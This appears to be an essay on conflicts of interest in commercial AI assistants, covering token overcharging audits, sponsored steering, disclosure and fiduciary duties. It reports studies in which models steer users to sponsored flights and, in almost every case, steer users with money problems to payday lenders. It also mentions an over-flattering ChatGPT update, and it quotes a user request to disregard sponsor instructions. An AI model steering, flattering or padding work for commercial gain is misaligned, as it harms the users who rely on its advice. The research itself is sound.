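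Some products combine several kinds of payment. Frontier's *Microsoft Makes Metered AI Default-On for Copilot Business CSP Sales* (2026) explains that from December 2026, new subscriptions bought through Microsoft's partners for one of its business assistants come with usage-based billing switched on. Customers pay for the subscription and separately for advanced tasks. This gives Microsoft a reason to steer customers from the included features to the metered ones.

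Anthropic says that its assistant, Claude, will stay free of ads and that advertisers will not influence its answers. This removes the advertising incentive, but any developer that charges for usage or subscriptions still has the others.

### Charging for tokens the model didn't use

A company that charges by the token also tells the customer how many tokens the model used. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) shows how the company could cheat. Suppose a user asks for the oldest city in the world and the model answers "Damascus" in two tokens, "Dam" and "ascus". The company could report four tokens, "Da", "ma", "s" and "cus", and charge twice as much for the same word. The user can't detect the overcharge because he sees only the word.

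This is overcharging, not induced demand, because the company doesn't persuade the user to want more. The study shows only that companies could do this, not that any do.

Making companies reveal how likely the model was to produce each token would help expose overcharging, because splitting a word into unusual tokens would look suspicious. Artola Velasco and colleagues prove that finding the most profitable split that still looks plausible is computationally hard in general, but a company can overcharge without finding it. With a small Llama model and settings that allowed unusual wording, a simple method inflated the bill by up to 11.2%. Under stricter settings, the gain fell to 1.8% or 0.28%.

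Competition might make the problem worse. A company could advertise half its rival's price per token but report twice as many tokens. It would earn the same from each answer and attract customers who compare only advertised prices. Artola Velasco and colleagues point out that the market includes a growing number of small companies with less reputation to lose.

Their remedy is to charge by the character. "Damascus" has eight characters however the company splits it, so the company gains nothing by misreporting the number of tokens. They also prove that no other pricing scheme that adds up a charge for each token removes the incentive to misreport. The company could report a token as separate characters, or the reverse, so the price of each token must equal the total price of its characters.

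To keep its average profit margin, a company would set

price per character = price per token × average number of tokens per character

If tokens cost $10 per million and average four characters, the new price is $2.50 per million characters. The company would lose money on some answers, especially in languages that take more tokens per character. But in tests with the Llama model, more than 92% of answers remained profitable.

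Charging by the character doesn't stop a company from making its model wordier. It also doesn't stop an assistant from rewriting code that already worked, since the new code contains real characters that can be billed.

Statistical audits could catch false token counts without changing the price. In Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez (2025), *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models*, an auditor uses the model's own probabilities to estimate how many tokens it would normally need to write each answer. The auditor subtracts this estimate from the reported number to get the excess E, and updates a score M after each answer:

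new M = old M × (1 + λE)

The score starts at 1, and the constant λ sets how quickly evidence builds up. For an honest company, E is zero on average, so the expected score stays at 1. The auditor flags the company if the score passes 20, which limits the chance of wrongly flagging an honest company to 1 in 20.

With λ = 0.07, a value from one of the tests, if a company added one token to every answer, the score would rise by 7% each time and pass 20 after about 45 answers. Real counts vary more. In the simulations, the audit caught cheating within about 70 answers and never flagged an honest company. It can also use old bills, so a company can't avoid detection by ceasing to cheat when the auditor arrives. But nobody has tried the audit on a real company, and the auditor needs access to the model's probabilities, which companies may want to keep secret.

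### One adviser with a billion clients

The 180 Swiss dentists disagreed about the same x-ray, so a patient who got bad advice from one had a good chance of getting better advice from another. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reports that more than 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week. If a model tends to misjudge a certain kind of case, most users with that problem may get the same bad advice, and asking it again won't help them much.

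A shared habit is also harder to discover by comparing clients. Wennberg found unexplained tonsillectomies because neighbouring towns performed the operation at different rates. If every town used the same assistant and it over-recommended the operation equally, no such difference would appear.

A developer can correct the habit for everyone at once, which is much faster than changing the habits of thousands of doctors. Lange mentions that OpenAI withdrew a 2025 ChatGPT update that made the assistant flatter users too much.

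Researchers can also run tests on a model that would be impractical with a dentist. They can give it the same case hundreds of times, changing one detail, without the model remembering the earlier trials. If they choose the case, they know what the client needs. For example, they could give a coding assistant a program with one planted bug and count how many other changes it makes.

Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated the flight experiment in this way, giving GPT-3.5 Turbo 1,200 choices between a cheap flight and an expensive sponsored one. Raising the website's commission from 1% to 20% changed the share of sponsored suggestions by only a few percentage points. Raising the customer's wealth from $500 to $200,000 increased that share by about 80 points. Separating two influences this cleanly in doctors would take a large field experiment.

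Such tests have weaknesses. GPT-4o suggested the sponsored flight 45% of the time, although the original experiment implied a rate of about 71%. Maier and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that OpenAI had changed the model without changing its name. If so, a model that passes a test may need testing again after the next update. The result also depends on how researchers grade the answers. When three models graded the same 1,000 replies, they counted 47%, 65% and 71% as recommending the sponsored flight.

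### Separating the adviser from the performer

American law stops doctors from sending Medicare patients to many businesses they own. Under a similar rule for AI, if one company's assistant recommended work, a different company's assistant would have to do it. The first company would then gain nothing by recommending needless work, as long as the two companies didn't pay each other for referrals.

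The rule would make assistants less useful. If one assistant reads 80,000 tokens of code to find a bug and uses 20,000 to fix it, the job takes 100,000 tokens. If a second assistant has to read the same code again before fixing the bug, the job takes 180,000. The user also has to wait longer and show private code to another company. Much of the value of an assistant that can carry out tasks comes from avoiding this double work.

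Separating product advice from sales also has a drawback. Qiu and Mei accept that users can benefit when a system finds relevant products and saves them effort. Requiring separation only for large jobs might be a reasonable compromise, since few people would want to involve a second company in fixing one line of code, but many might want one to check a proposal to rebuild a whole program. Even then, separation wouldn't correct a model that overrates AI work regardless of who does it.

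Developers can also keep paid content apart from the advice. Microsoft's Copilot, like ChatGPT, shows ads below the answer, while Google also puts some inside its AI-written search summaries. Lange wants developers to go further and separate the teams that work to keep users engaged from those that design and train the assistant. He thinks this is harder than removing a financial adviser's commission, because the commission is separate from the adviser's judgment. When a developer trains a model to maximise engagement, that commercial goal helps shape the model's judgment.

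### Payment and disclosure

A fixed price for a finished job would remove the reward for extra work, but it would also tempt the developer to do the job less carefully, so it should work best where the user can test the result, such as whether a program runs. Artola Velasco and colleagues mention a proposal to base the price on the quality of the text, though someone would then have to judge that quality. Any change might also lead developers to make up the lost income in other ways. Chinese hospitals sold more of other services when they lost their profit on drugs, and a developer that earns less from tokens may show more ads.

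Disclosing a commission didn't reliably improve human advice, and with an assistant it isn't always clear what to label. A "sponsored" tag works for a named product, but if a sponsor has influenced which facts the assistant emphasises, there may be no particular sentence to mark. Qiu and Mei therefore define commercial influence as a difference between two probabilities:

P(x | do(π), u, c) − P(x | do(∅), u, c)

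Here x is the promoted product, u is the user's preferences, c is the situation and π is the sponsor's intervention, with ∅ meaning no intervention. The word "do" means that someone deliberately sets this condition instead of observing it.

In Li's experiment with slanted questions, the recommender chose the sponsored product 70% of the time after slanted instructions and 40% after neutral ones, so the slant raised the rate by 30 percentage points. A developer could publish the same figure for its own assistant, or an auditor could measure it by running the assistant with both sets of instructions. Users can't measure it because they see only one of the two answers.

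### A second model, or a better question

Asking a second assistant is far cheaper than visiting a second dentist. Suppose each of two models misses 20% of needless recommendations. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 4% get past both. If they make exactly the same mistakes, 20% still get past, and the second opinion makes the user more confident without catching anything the first missed.

Models from the same company may well share mistakes. Maier and colleagues had graders judge whether a reply hid that a flight was sponsored, and measured their agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Two commercial OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, scored 0.56 with each other but only 0.14 and 0.16 with an open-weight OpenAI model, whose parameters anyone can download. A shared developer therefore doesn't guarantee agreement. The scores don't show which graders were right, but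 they suggest that a user should choose a second model that differs as much as possible from the first. The second model also shouldn't earn more by finding fault, as Medicare's paid reviewers do.

Users can also change their own request. In the main part of the study, Maier and colleagues added one of four short requests to the customer's message and kept the website's instruction to favour sponsors. The table shows how often the models suggested the expensive sponsored flight.

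| Customer's added request | Ten open-weight models | GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Disregard instructions to favour sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0% |

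The comparison table worked best, far better than anything the website did. When the website's own instructions told GPT-4o to serve only the customer, it still suggested the sponsored flight 26% of the time.

The request for a table also included an instruction to pick the cheapest flight, which left the model little to decide. Asking for the cheapest flight without a table worked nearly as well, so the table may not add much. The request to disregard sponsors is more encouraging because it worked without specifying what to choose.

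Maier and colleagues tested all four requests on flights, where customers know what they want and can read a price. Someone who can't judge whether a program needs a rewrite doesn't know which columns the comparison table should have, so the assistant chooses them. The researchers also didn't test the requests with users who had urgent money problems. The open-weight models recommended payday lenders to 96% of these users, and the two OpenAI models recommended them to all. Such users are unlikely to ask for a neutral comparison first.

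### Should developers owe users a duty of loyalty?

Lange argues that developers should have fiduciary duties to people who rely on their assistants over time. The developer controls the assistant, and users can't protect themselves against the developer's choices. Users also come to depend on the assistant as they share information with it and build habits around it. He thinks the duty arises because the developer also designs the assistant to present itself as acting for the user, and so invites the user's trust. Without that invitation, the other features wouldn't be enough, since an employer also has power over employees.

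He describes four duties:

- Loyalty means not putting the developer's interests above the user's.
- Care includes looking for harm that builds up too slowly for a user to notice.
- Good faith limits the reasons for which a developer may change an assistant that people already rely on.
- Candour requires the developer to tell users about important changes, and the assistant itself to be honest during conversations.

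A developer can breach the duty of loyalty without harming anyone. Lange compares such a developer to a trustee who invests trust money in a business she profits from. The trustee has done wrong even if the investment succeeds, because her own interest influenced the decision. Under this approach, as under the Stark law, no one has to prove what the adviser believed was best for the client.

A developer with a conflict of interest must eliminate it if possible. If not, the developer must keep it from affecting decisions about users, for instance through separate teams, independent reviews and records of why it made each choice. If that fails, it must stop the activity. Lange doesn't object to profit, but this last step could force a developer to stop training its assistant for user engagement.

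The idea has a precedent in law professor Jack Balkin's proposal that companies such as Facebook and Google should be "information fiduciaries" for their users. In *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries*, Khan and Pozen (2019) feared that this would make people complacent about the companies' power and lead them to give up on stronger regulation. Their blog post introducing the article, *Symposium*, lists more specific objections.

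One objection to making companies like Facebook "information fiduciaries", with legal duties to their users, is that directors already owe duties to shareholders, and what is good for Facebook's users is often bad for its shareholders. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries* (2020) defends the proposal against critics who consider it incompatible with Delaware corporate law. AI developers face the same conflict between users and shareholders, however the legal question is resolved.

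Khan and Pozen also argue that Facebook has little economic reason to put users first while its only paying customers are advertisers. This argument applies more to a free assistant with ads than to one that users pay for. Their objection that Facebook provides a communications network rather than expert judgment about each person is much weaker for AI assistants, which advise people individually. Their point about consent probably still holds, since someone who doesn't know how a developer trains its assistant can't really approve the terms.

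Lange responds by proposing narrower duties, which would apply to assistants that people use over an extended period, not to digital platforms in general. He wants them to supplement regulation and competition policy, not replace them. The duties would cover a general-purpose assistant that someone has used for months, but probably not a travel website's chatbot that someone consults once. They would therefore miss some of the situations in which researchers have found the clearest steering.

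Legal duties need enforcement. Australian financial advisers had a legal duty to act in their clients' best interests and often couldn't show that they had done so. Repeated tests could catch some breaches by AI developers, but if a developer trained a commercial goal into the model, an investigator might need the developer's internal records to find it.
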